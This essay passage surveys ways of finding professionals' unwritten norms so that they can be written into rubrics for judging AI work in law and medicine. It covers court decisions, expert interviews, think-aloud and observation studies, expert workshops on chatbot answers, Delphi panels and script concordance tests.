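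Under the opinion, the "appropriate" amount of verification of a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller sample against the contracts and found them accurate. The example does not specify how large the sample should be or which contracts it should include. A careful lawyer would probably include the longest and most unusual ones, since a tool that summarises standard leases accurately may still miss an unusual clause.

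Later guidance has filled some gaps and opened others. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited non-existent authorities in court. In one, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check its output against authoritative sources. This requirement is specific enough to become a criterion, though a competent lawyer would also read each case to see whether it supports the point. A December 2025 opinion from the New York City Bar requires lawyers to get a client's consent before using AI tools to record and summarise their calls.

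In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled, in United States v. Heppner, that legal privilege did not protect material that a defendant had produced with a chatbot while preparing for his case. A sensible lawyer now warns clients at the first meeting not to discuss their case with a chatbot, although the wording of the duty to keep clients informed has not changed. An evaluator who elicited norms for client letters in 2024 would need to elicit them again.

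### Finding unwritten norms in court decisions

Lawyers have long extracted unwritten rules from court judgments. *Making the Implicit Explicit* (Borges, Wüst and colleagues, 2022) turns this practice into a three-step method, because a self-driving car must obey German traffic law as courts apply it, not only as the regulations are written. The steps are to find relevant decisions or expert literature, extract the norm from each, and verify that the profession recognises it.

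One test of the method used the solid white line, which drivers must not cross. Lawyers searched two legal databases and a 141-volume collection of traffic cases going back to 1949. They examined 173 decisions, of which only 35 stated a norm. Three to five lawyers independently read each relevant passage. One proposed a version of the norm in the form "if..., then...", and the others accepted it or suggested different wording. They discussed any disagreements and voted, and almost always ended up unanimous.

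A norm counted as recognised if it appeared in a decision of the highest court or in at least two decisions, and no decision contradicted it. Every norm passed this test. Borges and colleagues explain that nearly all the published decisions came from appeal courts or the Federal Supreme Court, but because no norm failed, the results do not show that the test can catch a bad one.

Court decisions yielded many more norms than the one or two in the written regulation, though the paper gives the number as 21 in one passage and 16 in another. Eleven legal commentaries added four norms that the courts had not stated. The most useful norms were exceptions. A driver may cross the solid line to pass a parked vehicle if this endangers nobody, but not if the obstacle will be there only for a moment. A rubric with the single criterion "does not cross the solid line" would fail a car that crossed it where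 the courts allow.

Searching by hand is slow, so *Layer-of-Thoughts Prompting (LoT)* (2024) uses a language model for part of the work on another German traffic rule. The model first generates keywords for filtering the decisions, and the system then looks for sentences that add to, clarify or interpret the written rule. The paper measures success with a score that penalises missed sentences more than false alarms. This suits the search for tacit norms, because a practitioner can quickly reject a bad candidate but cannot review one the system missed.

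The same steps would work on malpractice decisions, which record norms that practitioners broke. In Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe (1980), a woman asked a Minnesota lawyer whether she could sue over treatment that had left her husband paralysed. He said he didn't think she had a case, and did not mention that she had two years to file one. She believed him, and the two years ran out. Expert witnesses testified that a lawyer in his position should have told her about the time limit, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict of about $650,000.

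In the German format, the norm is that if a lawyer turns down a claim, then he must tell the person how long she has to bring it. The norm passes the recognition test in Minnesota, but an evaluator would have to look for matching decisions elsewhere. It is very similar to the norm that the employment memo broke, and a real example shows why it matters.

Case law is a skewed sample of professional norms. Most malpractice claims settle without a judgment, and American juries usually give no reasons. German judges below the top courts decide which of their decisions to publish. People rarely sue unless they have lost something, so norms whose breach only wastes a colleague's time hardly ever appear in case law. Negligence law also sets only a minimum standard, while an evaluator may want to know what good work looks like. Disciplinary decisions are skewed in another way, because tribunals spend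 much of their time on dishonesty, stolen client money and sexual misconduct. An evaluator can learn little from such cases about how to write a discharge summary.

Hindsight is a further problem, since everyone in a malpractice trial knows that things went badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2023 experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń in which people read about a farm owner who decided not to put up flood barriers. In one version no flood came, and in the other an unexpected storm killed a worker and his two children. People who read the second version thought a flood had been objectively more likely, but the difference disappeared when participants saw both versions side by side. An evaluator who takes a norm from a malpractice case could similarly show practitioners the work with and without the bad outcome before asking whether it was acceptable.

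### Whether lawyers' shared habits are part of the law

Jiménez (2024), in *On Legal Expertise*, argues that lawyers' unwritten habits partly determine what the law is. Modern legal systems contain a huge number of statutes and decisions, and somebody has to identify which norms they make valid. Legal experts can do so reliably because they grasp what he calls the "deep cognitive structure" of law, meaning the habits, commitments and values behind legal argument in their jurisdiction. On his account, the content of the law depends on this shared grasp, so nobody could work it out from the authoritative texts alone.

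Jiménez includes experts with no official power, and he accepts that lawyers therefore make an important part of the law. His argument depends only on the social fact that they hold certain values, and he doesn't claim that those values are morally correct.

If he is right, agreement among lawyers helps to make a legal norm valid, so twenty lawyers who agree on a norm are doing more than reporting it. His argument concerns the content of the law, not what belongs in a memo. However, the Model Rules tie a lawyer's duties to what a prudent and competent lawyer would do, so the profession's habits still affect its written duties.

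The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to earlier papers in which Jiménez gave experts similar authority over legal concepts. The objection is that ordinary people also make law, for instance as jurors, and that judges and scholars often rely on the ordinary meaning of words such as "cause" and "consent". This is a serious objection for negligence, since an American jury may decide whether a doctor or lawyer behaved reasonably. It has less force for norms that juries never consider, such as how to organise advice for a partner.

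Professionals may also agree because they were trained alike. Flanagan (2023), in *The burning armchair*, suspects that legal philosophers may share intuitions about the nature of law because senior members of the field teach them to newcomers. Twenty lawyers who trained at similar firms might agree for the same reason. This matters less than it seems for a convention, which is still the convention if everyone learned it from their seniors. It matters more in medicine, because doctors can all learn the same mistaken belief about how patients' bodies work.

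### How the two professions differ

Evaluators should check medical norms against the evidence where there is any, however strongly doctors agree. In the 1980s many doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and suppressing them seemed sensible. A large trial then found that patients on these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. A few years before the trial, any panel of cardiologists might have endorsed a criterion that rewarded prescribing them. Legal norms have no equivalent of a placebo group, and the closest check is whether a court would accept the work.

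Doctors also judge an answer by what it might have missed and how quickly the patient needs help. If a man describes chest discomfort that is probably indigestion, a doctor would first address the possibility of a heart attack, which is less likely but could kill him that night. A reply that explains indigestion well but doesn't mention heart attacks until the fourth paragraph includes the right facts but puts them in a dangerous order. Lawyers also handle emergencies, such as a client facing deportation in the morning, but a rubric for most legal work can give less weight to the order of the points.

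The quality of a document depends much more on whose side the author is on in law than in medicine. A memo to a partner should be frank about the weaknesses of the client's case, while a brief to the court should present the case as strongly as honesty allows. A grader could therefore reward a lawyer for disclosing a weakness in the memo but mark the same paragraph down in the brief. Doctors sometimes argue for a patient, for instance in a letter to an insurer, but a discharge summary has no opposing side.

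Legal norms also vary by jurisdiction. Pneumonia has the same symptoms in Ohio and Texas, but the time limit for suing an employer may differ, and so may what local judges expect of a brief. A medical rubric also has to allow for local differences, such as which antibiotics still work in the area, but most of it will apply elsewhere.

Clients have more say over the work than patients do. Under the Model Rules, the client decides the objectives of the representation, including whether to settle. A patient can refuse any treatment but usually can't make a doctor provide one that the doctor thinks is wrong. A mild letter to a former business partner might look feeble to a lawyer who doesn't know that the client wants to keep the friendship. An evaluator should therefore tell lawyers who the client is, what the client wants and which jurisdiction's law applies before asking them what is missing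 from a piece of work. It is more useful to ask doctors what they would need to rule out before letting the patient go home.

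## Interviewing and observing practitioners

An evaluator who has read the guidelines, codes and court decisions will still not know many of the norms for an ordinary discharge summary or memo. To find them, she can interview practitioners about cases they remember, ask them to talk while they work, or sit beside them and watch. All three are forms of cognitive task analysis, the family of methods researchers used to find out what surgeons left out when they taught.

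### Lessons from expert systems

Programmers faced a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement with hundreds of if-then rules. One of the best known, Stanford's MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. The programmers had to get the rules from doctors, usually over many interviews, and experts often gave textbook rules that failed on cases they found easy. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, called this step, known as knowledge acquisition, the field's bottleneck.

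In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Hoffman compared ways of questioning experts by how many useful new facts each produced per minute of effort. Unstructured conversation did poorly, and experts revealed more when he gave them a list of facts to correct or a tough case to work on.

However, people may think a list is more complete than it is. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, cite research in which people made this mistake about a framework they were given to jog their memory. A doctor who reads a draft rubric may therefore correct a wrong item but not notice a missing one, so it is better to show her the draft late in the interview.

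Klein and MacGregor also advise interviewers to use a format that suits the way the expert thinks. A diagnostician who doesn't think in fault trees (diagrams of everything that could cause a failure) may misrepresent how she diagnoses if an interviewer makes her draw one. A spreadsheet with columns for criteria and points could have the same effect on a doctor who is used to thinking about patients.

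Gary Klein began by studying fire commanders and found that they rarely reported comparing options. They recognised a situation as typical, thought of the typical response, and looked for another only if the first would not work. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness and realised it would fail, rejected a second piece of equipment, and then thought of a ladder belt, which he used. If an interviewer had asked for his criteria for choosing rescue equipment, he might have described a comparison he never made.

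A doctor who reads a discharge summary probably doesn't run through a list of criteria, so a good interviewer asks her about a particular summary and what she did with it.

### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is the interview technique that came out of the fire studies. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* dates it to 1988, though Klein and MacGregor trace its development to fire studies from 1985 on. The method extends the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954 as a way of analysing jobs.

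The interviewer first helps the expert choose a hard incident. Much of what experts know has become automatic in routine cases, and they are novices when a case is wholly new, so Klein and MacGregor look for incidents between the two, in which somebody with less experience might have failed. They prefer incidents from the previous three months, although in their experience people remember critical incidents well even after a year.

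Next, the expert tells the whole story while the interviewer tries not to interrupt. This gives both of them an overview and establishes the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator.

They then go through the story again and build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment. This often exposes gaps, such as a decision the expert seems to have made before she had the information for it.

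On the next pass, the interviewer marks the decision points, which are moments when somebody could reasonably have done something else, even if the expert never considered it. Including alternatives that only a beginner would have chosen is useful because the expert may not feel that she decided anything.

The interviewer asks detailed questions, called probes, only after that. Some are about cues (what did you see or hear that mattered?), goals (what were you trying to achieve?) and alternatives (what else could you have done?). Others are about what the expert would have expected if events had gone differently. One probe for wildfire commanders is about how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where mistakes are most likely.

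Interviews and observation mainly give an evaluator a list of the cues that practitioners use and the mistakes that beginners make. Sieck's *What is Cognitive Task Analysis?* describes one list of cues that came from experienced paramedics who could recognise heart attacks before the standard symptoms appeared. The cues included changes in skin tone, skin temperature, breathing and mental state, and trainers then used them to teach new paramedics.

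The method has worked for desk jobs as well as firefighting, so it may suit routine work such as writing discharge summaries. When Klein's group interviewed data analysts, questions about sights and sounds weren't useful, so the interviewers asked about patterns and typical cases instead.

A bigger problem is that people remember vivid events. A doctor asked for a critical incident will describe the patient who nearly died rather than the fifty summaries that each took up ten minutes of a family doctor's time. An interviewer who also wants the everyday norms can ask for a second incident that was merely annoying.

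### A constructed interview

Suppose an evaluator interviews a hospital consultant about discharge summaries. The evaluator first asks directly what a summary must contain, and the consultant gives the usual list of diagnosis, treatment, medicines and follow-up. Then, without mentioning tests, the evaluator asks about a recent discharge that went worse than it should have.

The consultant remembers a man with pneumonia who had a fever on Thursday night. Early on Friday a nurse took blood for a culture. The man looked well by the ward round, so the consultant sent him home with antibiotic tablets. A junior doctor wrote the discharge summary that afternoon. On Sunday the culture grew bacteria that the tablets would not kill, and the laboratory phoned the ward, where nobody on duty knew him. His family doctor learned of the result on Wednesday, when the man's wife rang to say he was worse.

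The timeline shows two decision points: sending him home before the result, and writing the summary. The table gives five probes about them, with plausible answers and the norm each answer suggests. The answers are invented, and real doctors would have to confirm the norms.

| Probe | What the consultant might answer | Norm it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cue: "What catches your eye when you look at the notes now?" | "The culture. Nobody takes one on the last morning unless something worried them." | Say why the team ordered a late test |
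| Goal: "What did the family doctor need to be able to do?" | "Change his antibiotic on Sunday, without having to ring me first." | Say what to do if the result is abnormal |
| Alternatives: "What else could you have done on Friday?" | "Kept him in, but he looked fine. Or told one of my team to look up the result. I assumed somebody would." | Name the person who will check the result |
| Hypothetical: "What if the test had been for vitamin D?" | "Then a line at the bottom would do." | Put a pending test near the top only if its result could change treatment soon |
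| Novice error: "What would make you send this back to a junior?" | "It doesn't mention the culture, so it reads as if we'd finished. I'd also send back 'GP to chase results' if it didn't say which." | Name every pending test |

The last probe elicits the norm missing from the consultant's first list. To answer it, she has to recall bad summaries instead of imagining a good one, and think of juniors, who forget pending tests, instead of fellow consultants, who wouldn't need to be told. A law partner could answer the same question about an associate's memo, and a likely reply is "I had to work out the deadline myself."

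A practitioner either sends a document back or doesn't, but when people list what a document should contain, they mix requirements with things that would be nice to have. A rubric has to separate the two.

Consultants also send work back over matters of taste, so a useful follow-up is "Would you sign it anyway if the junior had gone home and the patient's taxi was waiting?" A consultant would probably sign a discharge summary that used too many abbreviations, but not one that omitted a culture result. Asking about returned work also covers only the mistakes that juniors make, and a language model may make others.

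Klein and MacGregor's chart of interview probes gives some support for asking about mistakes. They list five kinds of knowledge, such as rules, perceptual patterns and comparisons with earlier cases, and judge that questions about errors can elicit four of them, more than any other probe. They did not measure this, however, and the questions concern the expert's own errors. An interviewer could reasonably ask about other people's errors as well.

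### Whether people know their own reasons

The main objection to all this is that people may not know why they act as they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the case in 1977 in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of its causes, which an outsider could have supplied just as well.

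The consultant might be doing the same. Perhaps the summary annoyed her because it was badly laid out, and the culture was the most respectable reason she could find. This matters less for an evaluator than for a psychologist, because a norm can be good even if it wasn't her real reason. But if layout was the real cause, a rubric that mentions only the culture will pass summaries she would still reject. The interviewer can check this easily by adding the missing line and handing the summary back. If the consultant still won't sign it, something else is wrong with it.

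Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980, arguing that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked to report and when. While someone works on a problem, the thoughts she is attending to are in short-term memory, and she can say them aloud with little distortion. If a researcher asks her afterwards why she did something, she may never have attended to the answer, so she has to infer it. The stocking study asked that kind of question. But Ericsson and Simon accepted that people can't report processes they never attended to, which may include much of what makes someone an expert.

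The objection applies to the critical decision method because it asks about past events. Its probes about what the expert saw and did are safer than its probes about reasons. Klein and MacGregor warn that "why" questions can make people seem to know more about their own thinking than they do. Yet one of their probes for wildfire commanders asks what rule the officer was following, which could lead the officer to invent one.

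### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon's argument is the main justification for having people think aloud while they work. The practitioner first practises thinking aloud on something unrelated, such as a mental sum. The evaluator then gives her a real document and asks her to say whatever goes through her mind as she reads it. If she falls silent, the evaluator says only "keep talking" and does not ask why.

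Afterwards, the evaluator marks every place in the recording where the practitioner hesitated, reread something or looked for information. A lawyer reading the memo on the dismissed employee might say, "Strong claim, fine, dismissed in March... hang on, how long has she got?" The lawyer doesn't state a norm, but the evaluator can see that she looked for a deadline and didn't find one. The transcript also shows when she looked, which helps the evaluator decide where in the memo the deadline should go.

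Ericsson, with Mark Fox and Ryan Best, later pooled 94 studies that compared people thinking aloud with people working silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, although it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain themselves as they worked did change their performance, often for the better. A doctor who has to justify each correction might therefore apply stricter standards than she usually does, which would mislead the evaluator about the norms she follows in practice.

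The method's main weakness is that practitioners say little during familiar work, which, as Klein and MacGregor point out, is fast and automatic. A consultant can approve a routine summary in twenty seconds and say little more than "yes, yes, fine". She has more to say about documents with something wrong in them.

### Watching practitioners at work

Observation helps with norms that practitioners follow without putting them into words. An evaluator might spend a morning beside a family doctor as she works through hospital discharge summaries. The doctor goes straight to the list of medicines and compares it with her own records. One dose has been halved without explanation, so she phones the ward. The norm is that a summary should give the reason for every change of medicine. She might not have thought of this norm in an interview, because checking the list is habitual, but an observer would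 easily notice the phone call. The evaluator can ask about it as soon as the doctor hangs up, while she still remembers what she wanted to know.

Observing practitioners is slow, and an observer could watch for weeks without seeing a dangerous lab culture result arrive. Practitioners may also be more careful when they are being watched. In law, a client can lose legal privilege if an outsider sits in on a meeting with their lawyer.

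It can be quicker to give practitioners a task that forces them to use what they know. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, did this with seven cancer research teams over eight months. The teams needed to extract facts such as tumour stage from thousands of patients' notes. They helped design Libretto, a tool in which a clinician describes what she wants, a language model searches the notes, and she checks the results against the original text.

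Sivaraman and colleagues saw barriers in 12 of the 14 tasks. They had expected that clinicians would only have to tell the model what they were already doing, because the researchers on many of the tasks had gone through some patient records by hand, and a few teams had finished labelling a small dataset. Cancer stage was among the hardest things to extract, though one clinician had assumed it would be easy because "I know where to look." Different kinds of doctor describe stage differently, and it can change over time, so the instruction had to specify which stage and when.

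Other rules came out as the clinicians discussed the notes and the model's results. One said her team would never take a date of diagnosis from a provider's note, because it isn't always accurate. Another saw that the model had drawn two conflicting answers from a single pathology report. He explained that he would use the answer from the diagnostics section rather than the one from the clinical history, a rule that is hard to think of until the two sections disagree.

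Doctors often don't record a cancer patient's "performance status", a measure of how well the patient copes with daily life. One clinician described teaching students to work it out by reading the latest notes and checking whether the patient uses a walking aid or lives in a nursing home. He could state this norm readily because he had needed to teach it, which is another reason to ask experts about juniors.

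The figure of 12 out of 14 doesn't measure how much clinicians leave unsaid, because several of the barriers were faults or limits of the software. For instance, one early prompt produced more than 300 results for a single patient, most of them duplicates. The clinicians were also extracting facts for research, which is a narrower job than judging whether a document is good enough to send.

### How much these methods recover

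*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* has the clearest figures on how much interviews elicit. When surgeons described an emergency cut into the neck, prompting raised the average share of steps they mentioned from 44% to 66%. About a third of the steps were still missing after a structured interview by people who knew the method well.

Both numbers warrant caution. They are averages for only three surgeons, measured against a list that may include other surgeons' habits. The prompts also always came after the unprompted description, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. A comparison group that described the procedure twice without prompts would have shown how much the prompts contributed.

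Studies of training give indirect evidence that the recovered knowledge is worth having. In 2013, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon published a meta-analysis of experiments that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with other training. The average effect was about 0.87 standard deviations, which is large for education research and would put the typical trainee taught with cognitive task analysis ahead of roughly 80% of those taught in other ways. However, the number of studies was fairly small, the effect varied a lot with the method and the setting, and Feldon has helped to promote cognitive task analysis. At least one such experiment, the one on cricothyrotomy, also based both its teaching and its test on the same interviews. The result also doesn't show what share of experts' norms the interviews found.

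Interviewing more people can fill the gaps, but norms that few practitioners mention take many interviews to find. If a proportion *p* of practitioners would mention a norm when interviewed, and the interviews are independent, the chance that *n* interviews all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With six interviews, that chance is less than 2% for a norm that half of practitioners would mention, but 53% for a norm that one in ten would mention. It takes 29 interviews to have a 95% chance of hearing the less common norm at least once.

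Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson (2006) analysed 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and recorded when each new theme appeared. The first six interviews produced 73% of the themes they eventually found, and the first twelve produced 92%. The women were talking about their lives, not professional standards, so these numbers may not apply to interviews with practitioners. But six to twelve practitioners of one kind is a sensible first guess, and the evaluator can then continue until two or three interviews in a row add nothing new.

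When interviews stop producing new norms, it may only mean that this kind of practitioner has no more to say in this kind of interview. Colleagues tend to omit the same norms because they share training and templates. Twelve consultants from one hospital might all fail to mention that a family doctor needs to know why a dose changed, because none of them has ever had to phone the ward to ask. Interviewing a family doctor or a pharmacist would then probably add more than interviewing a thirteenth consultant.

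## Asking practitioners to decide concrete cases together

An interview depends on what one practitioner happens to remember. Evaluators can also use case-based deliberation, in which they give several practitioners the same case, ask each to decide it, and have them explain their decisions to one another.

Suppose an evaluator asks five employment lawyers what makes legal advice good. They will probably all agree that it should be accurate, clear and suited to the client, because agreeing commits them to nothing. She then shows them a message to a chatbot from a man who has just lost his job. His employer will pay him two months' salary if he signs an agreement by Friday, and he wants to know whether to sign. One lawyer would tell him not to sign anything yet. Another would first ask which state he lives in. A third would ask why he was dismissed, because a discrimination claim may be worth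 more than two months' pay. The lawyers needed these norms to answer him, but they had not mentioned any of them when asked about good advice in general.

Colleagues are also good at questioning each other's reasons. A lawyer who would let the man sign has to defend that decision to people who do the same work, and they may notice a weak reason that an outside interviewer would record without challenge.

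### Twenty lawyers and 33 questions from the public

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot such as ChatGPT should answer legal questions from the public. Twelve were attorneys, four taught law, three were students and one was a researcher. The experts met in seven small Zoom workshops in August 2023.

The researchers prepared 33 realistic questions. Some came from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice, and others drew on a team attorney's knowledge of legal practice. One person asked whether a court would admit the result of a lie detector test. Another sat on a company's board with his mother and wanted to know whether they could deduct their business trips.

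The researchers also wrote out seven ways in which a chatbot could respond, with an example of each:

1. Warn that the question may break the content policy.
2. Refuse, and suggest a professional.
3. Express sympathy, then refuse.
4. List relevant laws and cases without giving an opinion.
5. Help the user work through the question, asking for missing facts.
6. Help the user work through the possible outcomes.
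7. Recommend specific actions.

After an introduction, each participant had 10 to 15 minutes to look through 20 randomly chosen cases in a shared document and pick two to four. For each case they picked, participants chose one or more of the seven responses or wrote their own, and listed what had influenced their choice. The group then spent 30 to 35 minutes discussing their reasons. All but one participant judged two cases, and the other judged four. That makes 42 judgements for 33 cases, so few cases can have had more than two judges.

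From the documents and transcripts, Cheong and colleagues drew up 25 considerations in four groups.

| Group | Considerations | A point from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Identity, location, vulnerability, legal sophistication, resources, ambiguity, intent, reliability, power to act on the advice | Don't suggest medical treatment abroad to someone who can't travel |
| The question | Existing contracts, third parties, stakes, complexity, criminal or civil law, area of law, and whether the user wants information, an opinion or other help | Someone with a trespassing neighbour might benefit from a dashcam or a dog |
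| The AI system | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias | The law may have changed since yesterday |
| The effects | Impact on the user, impact on others | Advice in a harassment case could harm the victim again |

(The text of the paper counts eight considerations about the user, which would make 24 in all. Its diagram lists vulnerability separately, which makes 25.)

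Most of these are topics rather than norms. A grader given "location" wouldn't know what to check, but could check whether a response "asks which state the tenant lives in before interpreting the lease". Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how each consideration should change the response, so an evaluator would have to go back to the transcripts to work that out.

### Where the lawyers agreed

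Participants mostly favoured the middle of the list. Nobody chose the content warning and few chose to recommend actions. They most often discussed the idea that a chatbot should ask questions before it advises, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Lawyers don't take a client's account at face value, and several participants were frustrated that the cases left out facts they needed. "So many facts are missing," a law professor complained. Participants thought a chatbot could help users work out which questions to ask and which facts matter, which would also save time if the users later saw a lawyer.

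They agreed much less about what should happen once the facts were known. Most accepted that a chatbot may give legal information but were wary of legal opinions. Some said that telling a user that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state is information, while telling a man who fell asleep drunk in the driver's seat of a parked car that he may have committed the offence is an opinion. But the man presumably wants to know whether the law applies to what he did. Some participants also wanted to bar chatbots from predicting who would win or weighing the costs and benefits of suing.

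Participants' votes differed widely, and an evaluator who saw only the votes would have misread two of the participants. One attorney and one student included "recommend actions" among their choices for both of their cases, while the law professor and the researcher chose nothing more helpful than a plain refusal for either of theirs. But the attorney warned in the discussion that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them would "make the AI become your lawyer", and the researcher suggested that chatbots could help with screening interviews.

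Cheong and colleagues also report that participants who used AI more in daily life were more open to tailored advice. This is weak evidence, since there were only 20 participants and those who used AI more at work tended to be less open to such advice.

### What AI researchers had overlooked

The lawyers raised three legal problems that Cheong and colleagues say research on language models had neglected.

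The first is unauthorised practice of law. American states forbid people without a licence from giving legal advice. In California, a paralegal may gather facts and retrieve information but may not give legal advice. A chatbot that tells a tenant to withhold rent may be doing something a paralegal could not lawfully do.

A client's conversation with her lawyer is normally privileged, but a chatbot's developer may have to hand over her messages under subpoena, so one participant wanted chatbots to warn users of this. The warning looks sensible after the 2026 Heppner ruling, which denied privilege to a defendant's chatbot material.

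A lawyer is liable for negligent advice even when she gives it informally, while AI companies use disclaimers to leave the risk with the user.

Legal scholars had written about AI and unauthorised practice for years, and any lawyer could have looked up the rules. The workshops usefully brought these rules to the attention of people who build chatbots, but that is closer to correcting a difference in what the two groups notice than to discovering unwritten norms. An attorney gave a better example of an unwritten norm, which a survey would probably not have elicited. He described a religious federal judge in Washington state and said that if the defendant is a Christian, it really helps to start the sentencing hearing with a little prayer.

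Cheong and colleagues argue that cases give more fine-grained results than surveys or general principles. That is plausible, but they did not survey a comparable group of lawyers to test this.

### Clinicians deciding what a chatbot should say

The closest clinical counterpart comes from mental health. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 online workshops that OpenAI and a group of outside researchers ran from January to April 2024. Nine clinicians, eight with doctorates in clinical psychology, took part in the workshops, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. Early on, they mostly sorted example user messages into categories, and later they drafted, merged and voted on rules for the chatbot's behaviour.

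The clinicians had richer discussions when they had example conversations to look at. In one exchange about a user with dark thoughts, a clinician said the chatbot should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long the user had felt this way and what support she had. A colleague suggested asking the user to rate how safe she felt from zero to ten, in case she could not reach a professional quickly. Another said the chatbot should ask what she could afford before referring her to a therapist. The clinicians also spent a lot of time on the exact wording of category labels, which some of them regretted.

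Feng and colleagues then ran eight 90-minute sessions with ten mental health experts and twelve legal experts, in groups of two to four. After five minutes of introductions, each group spent 25 minutes writing rules for the chatbot's tone and another 25 on firm limits to its behaviour, with a software demonstration before each task. The group used PolicyPad, a shared editor with five sample conversations built in, for one task and a plainer editor for the other. In both editors, the experts could question a model that followed their draft rules. Each session ended with a 15-minute interview.

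The mental health groups wrote some rules that an outsider probably wouldn't think of. Two groups wanted the chatbot to borrow from motivational interviewing, in which a therapist draws out the client's own reasons for change, partly by repeating back what the client says. But both said it should not do this in high-risk situations. Another group wrote that a user in crisis should get the hotline number "without much additional text", an answer that a grader who rewards empathy and thoroughness would mark down.

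However, the discussion of motivational interviewing began with a written instruction to draw on real professional practice, not with a case. General prompts can therefore work too, at least when practitioners have a concrete product to apply them to.

Legal groups again wanted the chatbot to ask for facts first. One group wanted it to require the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer, and another listed the date of the offence, the location and the current status of the case. The groups disagreed about whether the chatbot should recommend actions. Feng and colleagues say that Cheong's participants, by contrast, unanimously opposed such recommendations, but Cheong's data show that at least two did not.

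About 52% of the rules that groups wrote in PolicyPad (40 rules) were new compared with published rules for AI models and the results of Cheong's workshops, against 18% (10 rules) in the plainer editor. This comparison does not isolate the effect of cases, because groups with the plainer editor could ask for the users' opening messages from the same conversations, and PolicyPad also offered rules drafted by a language model, all of which participants accepted. Experts rated other groups' rules from the two editors as about equally important. The two studies share four authors, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

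### Delphi panels

Confident speakers have an advantage in workshops. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* describes it as a series of anonymous rounds with controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Each expert rates a list of statements and can comment on them. The organisers report the group's answers, revise unclear statements and ask everyone to rate them again.

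The organisers decide beforehand what counts as agreement. In *Enhancing Patient-Centered Health Technology Assessment*, a study on spinal muscular atrophy, a statement was settled once at least 80% of the panel agreed or at least 80% disagreed. "I don't know" answers did not count. According to *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, thresholds of 70% to 80% are common. In a small panel, the choice of threshold can decide whether a norm passes. If nine of twelve doctors agree that a summary must name every pending test, the norm meets a 75% threshold but not an 80% one.

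The results also depend on who sits on the panel. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* divided 50 panellists into two arms to compare ways of revising statements between rounds. In the first round, before any revisions, one arm reached consensus on 20 of 28 statements and the other on 13.

Researchers already use Delphi panels to evaluate chatbots. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, a panel settled both the 25 test questions and the criteria for useful and safe answers. But Delphi is better at testing norms than at finding them, because panellists mostly rate statements that somebody has already written. The spinal muscular atrophy study edited a statement only if at least 10% of panellists suggested the same change. That rule excludes eccentric suggestions, but in a panel of 20 it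 would also exclude a change suggested only by the one family doctor who has had to phone the ward about an unexplained dose.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, from the 1980s, applies similar rounds to cases. A panel, typically of nine clinicians, privately rates from 1 to 9 how appropriate a treatment is for each of many patient descriptions. The members then meet to discuss the cases on which they differed, and rate all the cases again in private. This lets them ask about each other's reasons without having to announce a change of mind. A treatment counts as appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9 and the panel is not too divided. Under one common rule, a panel is too divided if at least three members rate the treatment from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. An evaluator could use the same procedure to have clinicians judge whether a discharge summary is fit to send.

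### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how trainees reason when the answer is uncertain. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks for language models, includes 750 of these questions from ten international datasets. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, test or treatment, then adds one new piece of information. The respondent rates how much this information weakens or strengthens the case for the original idea, from −2 to +2.

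A panel of experienced clinicians answers the test questions, and test-takers earn credit for each answer according to how many panellists gave the same one. Usually, the most popular answer earns one point, and any other answer earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

For example, a doctor suspects pneumonia in a man with a cough and a fever, then learns that his chest X-ray is clear. Of fifteen panellists, nine answer −1, three answer −2 and three answer 0. A trainee who answers −1 gets a full point, one who answers −2 or 0 gets a third of a point (3/9), and one who answers +1 gets nothing.

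This scoring needs a fairly large panel, because if three panellists give three different answers, all three answers earn full marks. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark for emergency medicine, used only three physicians because specialists' time is expensive.

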